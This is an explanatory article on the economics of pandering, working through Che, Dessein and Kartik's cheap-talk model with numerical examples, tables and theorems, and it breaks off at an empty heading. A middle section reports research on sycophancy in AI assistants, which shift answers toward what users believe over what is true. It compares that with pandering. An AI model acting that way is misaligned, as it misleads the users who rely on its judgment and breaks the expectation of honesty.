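# Pandering: why advisors recommend what the decision-maker already favors

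## What pandering is, and the setting in which it arises

In economics, an advisor panders by recommending an option that the decision-maker will accept more readily, despite knowing that another option is better for both of them. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) set out the standard model, intended for situations such as a chief executive pitching investments to a board, a consultant proposing a reorganization, or a seller facing a buyer who has read the reviews. More recently, economists have mentioned the model when discussing AI assistants, which often lean toward what their users already think.

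In their slides, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011) give the example of a university economics department with two candidates for one post. A dean decides whether to hire anyone and, if so, whom. She can read the CVs and recommendation letters but, unlike the department, she can't judge the research very well.

The department is the advisor and the dean is the decision-maker. The department's private information is what it knows about the candidates' research. The dean's outside option is to hire neither candidate, leave the post empty and keep the money. Whichever candidate is better for the department is better for the dean by the same amount, so they have no conflict over which of the two to hire. They disagree about leaving the post empty, which has some value to the dean but none to the department. The department therefore prefers even a mediocre hire to no hire, and the dean doesn't.

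The department first learns how good each candidate is, then sends the dean a message, and then the dean hires one candidate or nobody. She knows the department's interests and roughly how people with such CVs turn out, but she doesn't know how good these two candidates are.

### Cheap talk, and what a listener can make of it

The department's message is cheap talk, meaning that it takes no effort to send, the dean can't verify it, and it binds neither side. A doctorate isn't cheap talk, because it takes years to earn, and neither is a publication list, because the dean can look it up.

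Cheap talk takes no money or effort, but it can still carry information when the speaker has nothing to gain by misleading the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she can tell Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

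Game theorists assume that listeners revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The dean starts with a prior, her belief before anyone speaks, and ends with a posterior, her belief after hearing the message. To find the posterior probability of a state, she multiplies its prior probability by the chance that the advisor would send this message in that state, then divides by the sum of the same product over all states (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*). Say she thinks half of all candidates are outstanding. If the department praises every outstanding candidate and half of the ordinary ones, then out of 100 candidates it praises 50 outstanding and 25 ordinary ones, so a praised candidate is outstanding with probability 50/75, or two-thirds. If the department praises everyone, the probability stays at one-half. Discounting means giving a recommendation less weight because the advisor had a reason to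 make it anyway.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, plus the beliefs behind them. Neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. So if the department shades its advice in these models, the dean knows in which direction and how often, and she interprets the advice accordingly.

There is always an equilibrium in which the dean ignores the department's advice. If she ignores whatever it says, the department may as well talk at random, and if it talks at random, she is right to ignore it. Economists call this babbling. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco has no idea whether Sally is able, so under babbling it would put her in the undemanding job no matter what she said, even in the version where she has every reason to be honest. Farrell and Rabin think that is absurd. People who share a language start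 from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't rule babbling out. So when economists say that a model predicts honest advice, or pandering, they usually mean in one equilibrium among several, often the one that serves both sides best.

### What diverging interests do to advice

Most advice falls between Sally's two situations, with interests that overlap only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this case. The advisor knows a single number, such as a candidate's quality, and in the usual version of the model would like the decision-maker to act as if it were somewhat higher than it is. The size of this gap is the advisor's bias. The advisor can't credibly report the exact number, because if the advisor adds the bias to the truth, the listener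 subtracts it, so the advisor adds more, and so on. The advisor can still credibly report a range that contains the number, if the ranges are wide enough that claiming the next one up would raise the decision-maker's estimate further than the advisor wants.

Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bias is 1/10. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that the advisor can then credibly report whether quality is below or above 3/10. The listener estimates 3/20 on hearing "below" and 13/20 on hearing "above". An advisor with a candidate at exactly 3/10 would like the listener to believe 4/10, which is equally far from both estimates. He prefers to say "below" if the candidate is worse than that and "above" if the candidate is better, so he has no reason to lie.

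A larger bias allows fewer ranges. Slides by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, also titled *Comparative Cheap Talk*, give the cut-offs. Three ranges need a bias below 1/12, two need a bias below 1/4, and above 1/4 only babbling is possible. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the decision-maker does better the more similar the two sides' preferences are, under some technical assumptions and if both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. Babbling hurts the advisor too. With squared-error losses, he would lose only the square of the bias if the decision-maker could trust him completely, but under babbling he also loses the whole variance of the quality.

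### Why a ranking can be credible where praise isn't

By this reasoning, a professor who wants employers to hire all of her students can't influence them when she has only one student, because she'd call any student excellent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that with two students she can influence them by ranking the two. In their example, the employer hires any student whose expected quality is above 3/5, and quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without advice, the employer expects 1/2 from each student and hires neither. If the professor ranks them, the employer expects 2/3 from the higher-ranked student and 1/3 from the other, and hires the higher-ranked one.

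She could lie about the order, but that would only replace a better hire with a worse one, and she also likes placing good students. She can't exaggerate either, because a ranking that raises the estimate of one student lowers the estimate of the other by the same amount.

Comparisons can also help a seller whose customer may buy nothing. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's slides on *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a buyer chooses between two products and not buying, and the seller only wants a sale. The chance of a sale is 1/2 if she says nothing and 2/3 if she names the better product. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) points out a weakness in models of this type. The seller doesn't care which product the buyer takes, so she has no reason to lie or to be truthful, and a slight private preference for one product might determine what she says. The professor has a reason to be truthful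 because she gains more from placing the better student.

All of this depends on symmetry. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a complete ranking is an equilibrium, however much the advisor wants to oversell each option, if three conditions hold. The options must look alike beforehand, so that swapping their labels would leave the decision-maker's prior unchanged. Each party must care about every option in the same way. Both parties must also want to do more with an option the better it is (hire the better student, fund the better project). Some informative comparison generally remains possible under small departures from symmetry, though the decision-maker may have to discount it, and large departures can eliminate it.

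Real options seldom look alike. One candidate has a longer publication list or a degree from a better-known university, and Che and colleagues start from this kind of visible difference. Suppose the department follows a truthful ranking, meaning that it always names the better candidate without revealing how good that candidate is. The dean's estimate of the recommended candidate then depends on which of the two the department names. If the value of the empty post lies between the two estimates, she will hire one candidate if recommended but reject the other. The department expects this, so when the candidate she would reject is only slightly better, it panders by recommending the other one, because it prefers a decent hire to an empty post.

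Pandering sometimes benefits a candidate other than the dean's initial favorite. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already noticed that a professor facing a very high hiring bar might rank the less appreciated student first. Being ranked above a student with a strong reputation is a better sign than being ranked above an unknown, so this order makes it more likely that one of them gets a job.

### What pandering is easily confused with

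A department panders when it recommends a candidate because the dean is likely to approve, even though it would hire a better candidate if the choice were its own. This differs from the bias of a broker who recommends the fund that pays him the larger commission. The broker wants the client in that fund and would choose it himself if the client let him.

Flattery concerns how kindly the advisor speaks, and it can accompany any recommendation. A consultant may call a client's plan brilliant and then advise against it. A department may pander to a dean without saying anything kind. Research on language models makes the same distinction. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how positively it evaluates the position or the person. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports evidence that the two are also separate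 behaviors inside the models.

Honest agreement can look just like pandering. A patient is sure that her rash is an allergy, and her doctor examines it and agrees because it is an allergy. To tell from a recording of the visit that he wasn't pandering, one would have to know what he would have told a patient with the same rash who suspected something else.

An advisor can also be sincerely wrong. Suppose a mechanic misreads a fault and wrongly recommends a new fuel pump, which is what the customer expected to hear. The mechanic is not pandering, because he knows of no better repair. Records of who recommended what are therefore weak evidence of pandering by themselves. Researchers also need evidence of what the advisor believed, or of what he would have said to someone with a different opinion.

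### Sycophancy in AI assistants

AI assistants built on language models do something that looks a lot like pandering. AI researchers call it sycophancy, meaning that the assistant shifts its answers toward what the user seems to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, the tendency to give responses that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition with three conditions: the user gives some cue, the response moves toward it, and the move does epistemic damage, for instance by dropping a needed correction or a relevant alternative. This definition excludes warmth, agreeing with a user who is right, and changing an answer in light of new evidence. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*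 (2026) cites a survey in which experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify.

AI sycophancy looks like the department's pandering, but the definitions don't show whether the same mechanism is at work, because they describe the answers and not what produces them. Pandering in the economists' sense requires an advisor who knows more than the decision-maker and who stands to lose something if the decision-maker says no. Not all economic models of AI sycophancy include these conditions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the AI simply prefers messages that point in the direction the user already leans, and the risk of refusal plays no part. Users in that model discount the advice, on average by the right amount. The advice then brings people with opposite leanings closer together, though less so if they underestimate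 how sycophantic the AI is. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* compares its model with that of Che and colleagues, but in its model the company behind the assistant commits to a reporting policy that the user knows, which the department has no way of doing.

The two explanations predict different behavior. An assistant that pandered would tilt its advice further toward what the user already favored as the user's alternatives to following the advice improved, at least until the user stopped listening. It would stop tilting its advice if the user let it make the decision. An assistant that merely liked to agree would have no reason to change in either case.

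## A worked example: how honest advice stops being credible

Che and colleagues begin with an example small enough to solve by hand. An advisor knows the values of two projects. Project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two is worth either 4 or 6. Each project's two values are equally likely, and knowing one project's value doesn't help in guessing the other's. That makes four equally likely cases, written with project one's value first: (1, 4), (1, 6), (7, 4) and (7, 6).

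The advisor names a project, and the decision-maker either approves it or takes her outside option. As with the department and the dean, both get the value of an approved project, but only she gets anything from the outside option, an amount b0 that both know. The example is interesting only when b0 is between 4 and 6, because she would approve project two whatever its value if b0 were lower, and would never approve it if b0 were higher.

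Before any advice, project one is worth 4 on average and project two is worth 5. A decision-maker with no advisor therefore chooses project two if b0 is below 5 and the outside option if b0 is above 5.

### Honest advice, up to an outside option of 5

Suppose the advisor is truthful and always names the better project. Whatever project two is worth, project one is better if it is worth 7 and worse if it is worth 1. So when the decision-maker hears "project one", she knows it is worth 7.

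When she hears "project two", she learns that project one is worth 1 but nothing about the value of project two, because the advisor would have recommended it over a project worth 1 whether it was worth 4 or 6. Her estimate of project two stays at 5.

Project two has the higher average before any advice (5 against 4), but project one has the higher expected value once a truthful advisor names it as the best (7 against 5). In the paper's terms, project one is "conditionally better-looking".

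If b0 is at most 5, the reversal does no harm. The decision-maker approves whichever project the advisor names. He gets the value of that project, so he names the better one. The decision-maker's average payoff is (7 + 7 + 4 + 6)/4 = 6.

If b0 rises to 5.2 and she still believes that the advisor ranks truthfully, she will approve project one, which she values at 7, and turn down project two, which she values at 5. In case (1, 4), the advisor then gets nothing if he names project two, because she turns it down, and 1 if he names project one, because she approves it. So he names project one, and he would do the same in case (1, 6). But then he names project one in all four cases, so his recommendation gives her no information. She values project one at its original average of 4 and turns it down too.

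Following honest advice every time would give her 6 on average, while the outside option gives her only 5.2. But whenever she hears "project two," she can do slightly better by refusing it, and the advisor knows she will. If she could commit to approving whatever he named, the problem would disappear.

### Building the pandering equilibrium

For b0 between 5 and 5.5, there is an equilibrium in which the advice is still partly informative. The decision-maker always approves project one when the advisor names it, but she approves project two only sometimes. The advisor names the better project in three of the four cases. In case (1, 4), he sometimes names project one, although project two is better for both of them.

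We first find how often she approves project two. In case (1, 4), the advisor gets 1 for certain if he names project one. If he names project two, his expected payoff is 4 times the probability that she approves it. The two payoffs are equal if that probability is 1/4.

No other probability would hold up:

- If she approved project two more often than that, the advisor would always name it in case (1, 4). He would be ranking truthfully again, her estimate would fall back to 5, and she would turn it down every time.
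- If she approved it a little less often, he would never name it in case (1, 4). "Project two" would then mean (1, 6), and she would want to approve it every time.
- If she approved it less than 1/6 of the time, he would never name it at all, and she would be back to valuing project one at 4.

With an acceptance probability of 1/4, the advisor has no reason to misreport the other three cases. In (1, 6), naming project two gives him 6/4 = 1.5 on average, more than the 1 he would get from naming project one. When project one is worth 7, naming it gives him 7, while naming project two would give him at most 1.5.

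The second thing to find is how often he names project one in case (1, 4). Call this probability p. The decision-maker approves project two some of the time and refuses it the rest of the time, which makes sense only if approving and refusing are equally good for her. Her estimate of project two must therefore equal b0 exactly. She hears "project two" always in case (1, 6) and with probability 1 − p in case (1, 4), so her estimate is

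[4(1 − p) + 6] / (2 − p).

Setting this equal to b0 and solving for p gives

p = (2b0 − 10) / (b0 − 4).

When b0 is 5.2, p is 0.4/1.2, or one-third. You can check the rest by imagining twelve decisions in which each case comes up three times.

| Values (project one, project two) | Decisions | Advisor names project one | Advisor names project two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (7, 6) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
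| (1, 4) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 6) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The advisor names project two five times. It is worth 4 in two of those cases and 6 in the other three, so its average is 5.2, as required. He names project one seven times. It is worth 7 in six of those cases and 1 in the other, so its average is about 6.14. That is well above 5.2, so she is right to approve project one every time.

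Her average payoff is (43 + 26)/12 = 5.75. How often she refuses project two doesn't affect this average, because she expects 5.2 whether she accepts or refuses it. She gets 0.25 less than she would from honest advice that she always accepted. The whole loss comes from the one decision in twelve where she gets a project worth 1 instead of one worth 4.

The advisor loses far more. He gets 7 in each of the two cases where project one is good, 1 in case (1, 4) and 1.5 on average in case (1, 6), for an overall average of 4.125. He would average 6 if she always accepted honest advice. Most of his loss comes from her refusals, which give him a payoff of zero without lowering her average payoff.

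### Does anyone really toss a coin?

The decision-maker doesn't have to approve a proposal at random with probability 1/4, which would seem odd for a board or a dean. In the working paper, Che and colleagues point out that the logic also holds if the advisor is slightly unsure how good the decision-maker's outside option is.

Their argument applies to these numbers. Suppose she knows her own b0, but the advisor knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5.1 and 5.3. If he names project one in case (1, 4) about 26% of the time, her estimate of project two is 5.15. She then approves project two if her b0 is below 5.15 and refuses it if her b0 is above. Her b0 determines her decision, but the advisor, who doesn't know b0, sees a one-in-four chance that she will approve project two.

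The advisor's own coin toss arises because each project has only two possible values. In the working paper's version with continuous values, he never randomizes. Project one is equally likely to be worth anything from 1/3 to 4/3 there, and project two anything from 0 to 1. Honest advice works until the outside option reaches about 0.78. Above that point, the decision-maker sometimes refuses project two, so the advisor names it only when it is sufficiently better than project one. With an outside option of 0.8, for example, it must be at least 1.2 times as good. This raises her estimate of project two, when he names it, from 0.78 to 0.8, just enough to make it acceptable. When project two is only slightly better, he names project one instead, because the gain isn't worth the risk of a refusal.

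### Why advice collapses above 5.5

In the two-value example, a better outside option requires more pandering. The next table is calculated from the same formulas. Throughout this range, the decision-maker's estimate of project two equals b0. For every b0 above 5, she approves it a quarter of the time.

| Outside option b0 | Chance that the advisor names project one in case (1, 4) | Her estimate of project one on hearing it named | Her average payoff |
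|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.1 | 0.18 | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| 5.2 | 0.33 | 6.14 | 5.75 |
| 5.3 | 0.46 | 5.88 | 5.65 |
| 5.4 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 5.57 |
| 5.5 | 0.67 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

An advisor who panders recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, so his recommendation of it raises the decision-maker's estimate of its value. But each time he holds project two back, he instead recommends project one, which is worth only 1, and this lowers her estimate of project one when he recommends it. The two estimates meet at 5.5, the value of the outside option.

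Beyond that point he can't make both projects acceptable to her. If b0 = 5.6, he would have to name project one in three-quarters of the (1, 4) cases to make project two acceptable. Her estimate of project one would then be about 5.36, and she would turn it down. He can't get just one project approved either. If she approved only one, he would always name it, so she would expect its average value, which is 4 for project one and 5 for project two. Both are below 5.6, so she takes the outside option whatever he says.

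The breakdown is sudden. At 5.5 the advisor can still get project one approved every time, but slightly above 5.5 he can't get anything approved, even when project one is worth 7 and both of them would gain a great deal from it. The decision-maker ends up with 5.6, although she would still have got 6 by always accepting honest advice.

### The decision-maker knows

At b0 = 5.2, the decision-maker knows that one in seven recommendations of project one is for a bad project that the advisor named only because she was sure to approve it, so she isn't deceived in this equilibrium. She can't tell which recommendation is the bad one, but approving all seven is still better than approving none. She already discounts the advice, valuing project one at 6.14 when the advisor recommends it instead of the 7 she would assign if the advisor were truthful.

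She also knows that the advisor holds project two back, and she only ever approves it for that reason. Under a truthful ranking, a recommendation of project two would leave her thinking it equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The pandering advisor sometimes holds it back when it is worth 4 but never when it is worth 6, so the chance of a 6 rises to three in five and her estimate rises from 5 to 5.2. He recommends project two in five decisions out of twelve, compared with six under a truthful ranking, but she approves it in a quarter of those five and would have approved it in none of the six. Project one also gains, because he recommends it seven times instead of six and she approves it every time. In their slides, Che and colleagues make the same point about projects in general, that both do better under pandering than under a truthful ranking.

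The distortion could not have gone the other way, toward project two, even though project two has the higher average. Suppose she approved project two more readily than project one. The advisor would then never name project one when it was worth only 1, so if he did name it, she would know it was worth 7 and would approve it every time, which contradicts the supposition. If he never named project one at all, she would learn nothing from hearing him name project two and would refuse it.

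Babbling is also an equilibrium here. At b0 = 5.2, it would give her 5.2 and him nothing, while the pandering equilibrium gives her 5.75 and him 4.125, so both prefer the pandering equilibrium.

A decision-maker who didn't know about the pandering would do much worse. Suppose b0 = 5.2 and she believes the advisor always names the better project. She approves project one, thinking it is worth 7, and refuses project two, thinking it is worth 5. The advisor sees this and names project one in every case. She approves it every time and gets 4 on average, which is less than the outside option would have given her.

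The advisor gets 4 on average from this trusting client too, less than the 4.125 he would get from a decision-maker who saw through him. The difference comes from case (1, 6), where the naive decision-maker makes him settle for a project worth 1, while the wary one gives him a one-in-four chance of a project worth 6. As Che and colleagues observe, he would want to tell her about the conflict of interest, because she would then give some weight to his recommendation of project two. According to the working paper, even a moderate chance that the decision-maker is naive leads to more pandering, which leaves both the advisor and a decision-maker who isn't naive worse off.

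## Which option is pandered to, and how strongly

In the example with two values per project, the advisor pandered toward the riskier project, which had the lower average value. That result could depend on the particular numbers chosen. To find out what determines the direction of pandering in general, Che and colleagues let each project's value lie anywhere in a range.

The setting is otherwise the same. Only the advisor knows the two projects' values, b1 and b2. The outside option gives the decision-maker b0 and the advisor nothing, and either project could be better or worse for her than that option.

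### Two rules that have to fit together

Write q1 for the probability that the decision-maker approves project one when the advisor names it, and q2 for the same thing with project two. Naming project one gives the advisor q1·b1 on average, and naming project two gives him q2·b2. So he names project one whenever

q1·b1 > q2·b2.

If the decision-maker is equally likely to approve either project, the advisor recommends the better one. If she always approves project one but approves project two only 80% of the time, he recommends project two only when it is at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as good. He is pandering toward project one, and he panders more the lower her probability of approving project two (q2) is.

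This rule depends only on the ratio of the two values. With a hurdle of 1.25, the advisor names project one when the values are 5 and 6, and also when they are 50 and 60, although the second mistake loses both sides ten times as much. He can't fix this by adding that project two is superb. If one way of praising it won approval more often than another, he would use that wording every time, and it would mean no more than "project two". Che and colleagues prove that, apart from knife-edge cases, the advisor in every equilibrium in effect just names one project or the other.

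The decision-maker approves a project only if, given how the advisor chooses which project to name, she expects it to be worth at least b0 and at least as much as the other project. If she expects it to be worth more than both, she always approves it. Her estimate of a project must therefore equal b0 exactly for her to approve it only some of the time, as happened with project two in the worked example.

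### What makes the direction predictable

E[b1 | b1 > b2] is the value the decision-maker expects from project one when she knows only that it is better than project two. Che and colleagues call two projects strongly ordered if they meet conditions R1 and R2.

R1 is the condition that E[b1 | b1 > b2] > E[b2 | b2 > b1]. This makes project one the conditionally better-looking project, meaning the one with the higher expected value given that it is the better of the two. R1 is a weak assumption, because the two expected values will nearly always differ and the condition only determines which project is labeled "one".

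R2 is more demanding. It requires that the more decisively a project beats its rival, the more she should expect it to be worth. Formally, for each project i and its rival j, E[bi | bi > k·bj] must not fall as k rises.

This does not always hold. Suppose project one is worth 3 or 6 and project two is worth 1 or 4, all equally likely. If she learns that project one is better, she expects it to be worth 5. If she learns that it is more than twice as good, she expects only 4.5, because the stronger claim rules out the case (6, 4), in which both projects take their higher value. A bigger lead raises her estimate of project one by suggesting that it is strong, but also lowers that estimate by suggesting that project two is weak and so easy to beat. R2 requires the first effect to be at least as large as the second.

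Let F(b) be the chance that the rival is worth less than b. R2 holds if a 1% increase in b raises F(b) by a percentage that never grows as b gets larger. *Online Appendices for Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2011) shows that many textbook distributions meet this condition, including the uniform, exponential, Pareto and Weibull.

### Three ranges of the outside option

When projects are strongly ordered, the advisor panders toward project one if he panders at all. Che and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that in any equilibrium where the decision-maker ever approves project one, she approves it at least as readily as project two, and strictly more readily unless she always approves both.

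The theorem then describes the best equilibrium, which both sides prefer to every other. It depends on the outside option:

- Up to b0 = E[b2 | b2 > b1], the advisor ranks truthfully and she approves whatever he names.
- Above that and up to a second threshold, she always approves project one but only sometimes approves project two. He panders, and he panders more as b0 rises.
- Beyond the second threshold, she takes the outside option whatever he says.

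The first threshold is the value the decision-maker expects from the worse-looking project when an honest advisor recommends it. Advice therefore stays honest only as long as she would accept that recommendation.

Exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones rare, give simple numbers. Let project one average 3 and project two average 2. If a project with an exponential value is known to be worth more than some amount, it exceeds that amount by its original average, on average, however large the amount is. Under honest advice, the project he names is worth more than the losing project, whose value averages (3 × 2)/(3 + 2) = 1.2 whichever project loses. She therefore expects 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 from project one when he names it and 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 from project two when he names that, so the first threshold is 3.2.

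Now let b0 be 3.4. Honest advice would leave her estimate of project two 0.2 short. If the advisor names it only when b2 is above b1/q2, he raises her estimate to 2 + 6/(3 + 2·q2). Setting this equal to 3.4 gives q2 ≈ 0.64, so she approves project two about 64% of the time, and he names it only when it is at least 56% better than project one. With averages v1 and v2, the general formula is

q2 = (v1/v2) · (2·v2 − b0)/(b0 − v2).

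The second threshold is 3·v1·v2/(v1 + v2), or 3.6 with these averages. The table follows from the same formulas.

| Outside option b0 | Chance that she approves project two | Lead that project two needs | Share of cases in which he names project one | Her estimate of project one | Her average payoff | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.00 | none | 60% | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
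| 3.3 | 0.81 | 24% | 65% | 4.05 | 3.79 | 3.57 |
| 3.4 | 0.64 | 56% | 70% | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.39 |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| 3.6 | 0.38 | 167% | 80% | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.15 |

A better outside option increases pandering because it raises the standard that project two has to meet. To meet a higher standard, the advisor must recommend project two only when it is far ahead, and he does that only if the decision-maker rejects it more often. As in the worked example, her estimate of project one falls as the outside option improves, until the two are equal, here at 3.6. If the outside option rises just above 3.6, his payoff drops from 3.15 to zero.

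When the decision-maker's outside option, b0, rises from 3.2 to 3.6, her payoff falls from 3.80 to 3.60. She loses even though she could ignore the extra value, because the advisor's recommendations get worse as b0 rises and refusing project two gains her nothing on average, as in the worked example. Her outside option must reach 3.8 before she is as well off as she was at 3.2.

Her loss starts small, though, because the first projects he misranks are nearly equal in value. It equals 1.25 times the square of the distance between b0 and 3.2, so the first 0.1 of distance adds about 0.01 to the loss and the last 0.1 adds about 0.09.

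Leong, Li and colleagues (2022) tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment in *Cheap talk with outside options*. As the outside option became more valuable, the advice became less informative and decision-makers took the outside option more often. Some of the pandering also favored the conditionally better-looking project, as predicted.

All of this assumes the advisor knows b0. A seller often doesn't know what else a buyer could do with her money. In Che and colleagues' extension to this case, the decision-maker knows her own b0, but the advisor thinks it could be anything from zero up. He then has no range in which he ranks truthfully. He always has some reason to shade his ranking toward project one, because some decision-makers he might face would accept it and refuse project two. She wants him to believe her alternatives are poor, since he would then pander less, but he has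 no reason to believe her unless she can prove it.

### A stronger rival can help

If project one's average rises from 3 to 4 while b0 stays at 3.4 and project two's average stays at 2, project two benefits. The decision-maker approves it about 86% of the time rather than 64%, and the lead it needs shrinks from 56% to 17%.

Beating a project that averages 4 is stronger evidence of project two's quality than beating one that averages 3, so her estimate of project two under honest advice rises from 3.2 to 3.33, although the project itself hasn't changed. The advisor then needs much less pandering to raise her estimate to 3.4. He names project two in 30% of cases with either rival. She therefore ends up with project two in about 26% of cases instead of 19%, even though it is now the better project a third of the time instead of two-fifths.

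Theorem 2 of Che and colleagues generalizes this. If either project improves, meaning that higher values become relatively more likely throughout its range, the decision-maker approves both projects at least as readily as before, provided they remain strongly ordered. The same is true if the advisor adds a second project to a list of one.

The advisor therefore never gains by hiding a project. Suppose the two projects have average values of 3 and 2, and the outside option is worth 3.1. The decision-maker would refuse either project if it were the only one he could offer, because neither average reaches 3.1. When he can offer both, she expects 4.2 or 3.2 from the one he names, depending on which it is, so she always approves it.

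### Is it the option she already favors?

The project with the higher average is always the conditionally better-looking one when values are exponential, or when they are uniform over ranges of equal width, one lying higher than the other. In these cases the advisor panders toward the project the decision-maker favored beforehand.

Even then, the option the advisor panders toward may not be what the decision-maker would have chosen by herself. If the two projects have averages of 3 and 2 and her outside option is worth 3.4, she would approve neither without advice, although she prefers project one to project two. If project one's average rises to 4, she would choose it without advice, so an advisor who panders steers her toward the choice she would have made anyway.

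Sometimes the advisor panders against her initial favorite. The project worth 1 or 7 was one example, and Che and colleagues give a recipe for many more. It uses two projects with the same pattern of values in the upper range, one of which has an extra chance of being a dud. Suppose project one is equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 6, and project two anything from 2 to 6. Project two has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, so she would prefer it without advice. But project one can be the better project only by beating something worth at least 2, whereas project two is sometimes better just because project one is a dud. Under honest advice she would expect about 4.67 from project one and 4.44 from project two. If her outside option is worth 4.46, she would turn down an honest recommendation of project two, so the advisor panders toward project one.

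In this example, he still recommends project two more often, in about 53% of cases, because it is usually the better project. Under honest advice he would have recommended it in 60%. So to identify the option pandered to, a researcher has to compare his recommendations with those an honest advisor would have made. Researchers can't identify it by counting recommendations or by asking people which option they liked at the start. For the same reason, "what the decision-maker already favors" is only shorthand for the conditionally better-looking option.

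### Weaker conditions, other equilibria, more options

R2 matters mainly for the claims about how strongly the advisor panders. Che and colleagues' Theorem 3 requires a weaker condition for the direction of pandering alone. Project one must look better under honest advice, and must still look better however much the advisor shades his advice toward project two.

The proof generalizes the argument from the worked example. If the decision-maker approved project two more readily, the advisor would name project one only when it was well ahead. Her estimate of project one would then exceed her estimate of project two, which is at least b0, so she would have to approve project one every time, contradicting the assumption. Truncated normal distributions typically meet this weaker condition while failing R2. If even the weaker condition fails, the same advisor can pander toward project one at some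 values of the outside option, b0, and toward project two at others.

Theorem 1 also doesn't guarantee that people will reach the best equilibrium. With averages of 4 and 2 and an outside option of 3.4, there is another equilibrium in which the advisor always names project one, the client always approves it, and she would refuse project two if he named it. An observer would see an advisor who keeps recommending the project the client already prefers. Che and colleagues don't count this as pandering, because the advisor has no way to get project two approved.

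They also find such equilibria implausible. If an advisor could have won approval for project one just by recommending it, but recommended project two instead, the decision-maker should infer that project two is exceptionally good and approve it. I find this argument persuasive for a careful board of directors, but less so for a customer who has stopped listening.

With three or more projects, the same three ranges appear under a stricter version of strong ordering. Advice stays honest only until the outside option exceeds the decision-maker's estimate of the least impressive project, given that an honest advisor has named it the best. The advisor still does best in the equilibrium with the highest acceptance probabilities, but the decision-maker may not. With four projects, for example, that equilibrium could involve less pandering toward project one but more toward project two over project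 three, and she may mind the second distortion more.

### When the advisor has a favorite too

So far the advisor and the decision-maker have agreed about which project is better, but their preferences can differ. A seller may earn a larger margin on one product, or a department may like one candidate's field. Che and colleagues model this by multiplying the advisor's benefit from project one by a number a. If a is above 1, the advisor values project one more, relative to project two, than the decision-maker does, and if a is below 1, he values it less.

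In the example with averages of 3 and 2 and an outside option of 3.4, the decision-maker will accept project two only if the advisor limits his recommendations of it to cases where it is at least 56% better for her than project one. This threshold doesn't depend on his tastes. If a is 1.2, his preference for project one already makes him recommend project two less often, so she can approve it 77% of the time instead of 64%. If a is about 1.56, his preference alone is enough to meet the threshold, and she approves everything he recommends. Her average payoff is 3.75 in all these cases. The bias replaces the pandering without adding to it, and only the advisor gains, because she refuses him less often.

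Pandering can help the decision-maker if the advisor is biased the other way. Suppose a is 0.8, so, left to himself, he would name project two even when it is up to 20% worse for her. With an outside option of 3.2, she approves project two exactly 80% of the time, which cancels his bias, so he names whichever project is better for her. With this advisor, raising her outside option from about 3.09 to 3.2 makes her better off.

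If the two projects look identical to the decision-maker but the advisor prefers one of them, pandering always helps her. He knows that she'll be suspicious when he recommends the one he prefers, so he recommends it less often than he would like.

Chiba and Leong (2015), in *An example of conflicts of interest as pandering disincentives*, found a case where adding a second conflict of interest improves the advice itself. Chiba and Leong (2023) set out the model in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*. Exactly one of two projects will succeed, each is equally likely to be the one, and the advisor has a hint about which. If project one succeeds, it pays both sides 1. If project two succeeds, it pays each side more or less than that, depending on their tastes. In the simplest version, the decision-maker alone bears the cost of going ahead, which she learns after hearing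 the advice. The cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some large amount, so her chance of approving a project is proportional to what she expects from it.

Suppose the hint is right 70% of the time and a successful project two is worth 0.5 to the decision-maker. If the advisor is honest, she expects 0.7 from project one when he recommends it and 0.35 from project two when he recommends that, so she is twice as likely to approve project one when he recommends it as project two when he recommends that.

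In the first case, the advisor shares the decision-maker's tastes and his hint points to project two. If approved, project two is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to him, and project one is worth 0.3. This advantage is too small to make up for project two having half the chance of approval, so he recommends project one whatever his hint, and she learns nothing from his recommendation.

Now suppose he values a successful project two at 1, twice as much as she does. Project two is then worth 0.7 to him once approved, which is more than twice 0.3, so he follows his hint. Her average payoff is more than a fifth higher than with the advisor who shared her tastes. But if he valued project two above about 4.7, he would name it regardless of his hint. She does best with an advisor whose tastes differ from hers moderately and in the right direction, which isn't easy to arrange.

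### When the same choice comes round again

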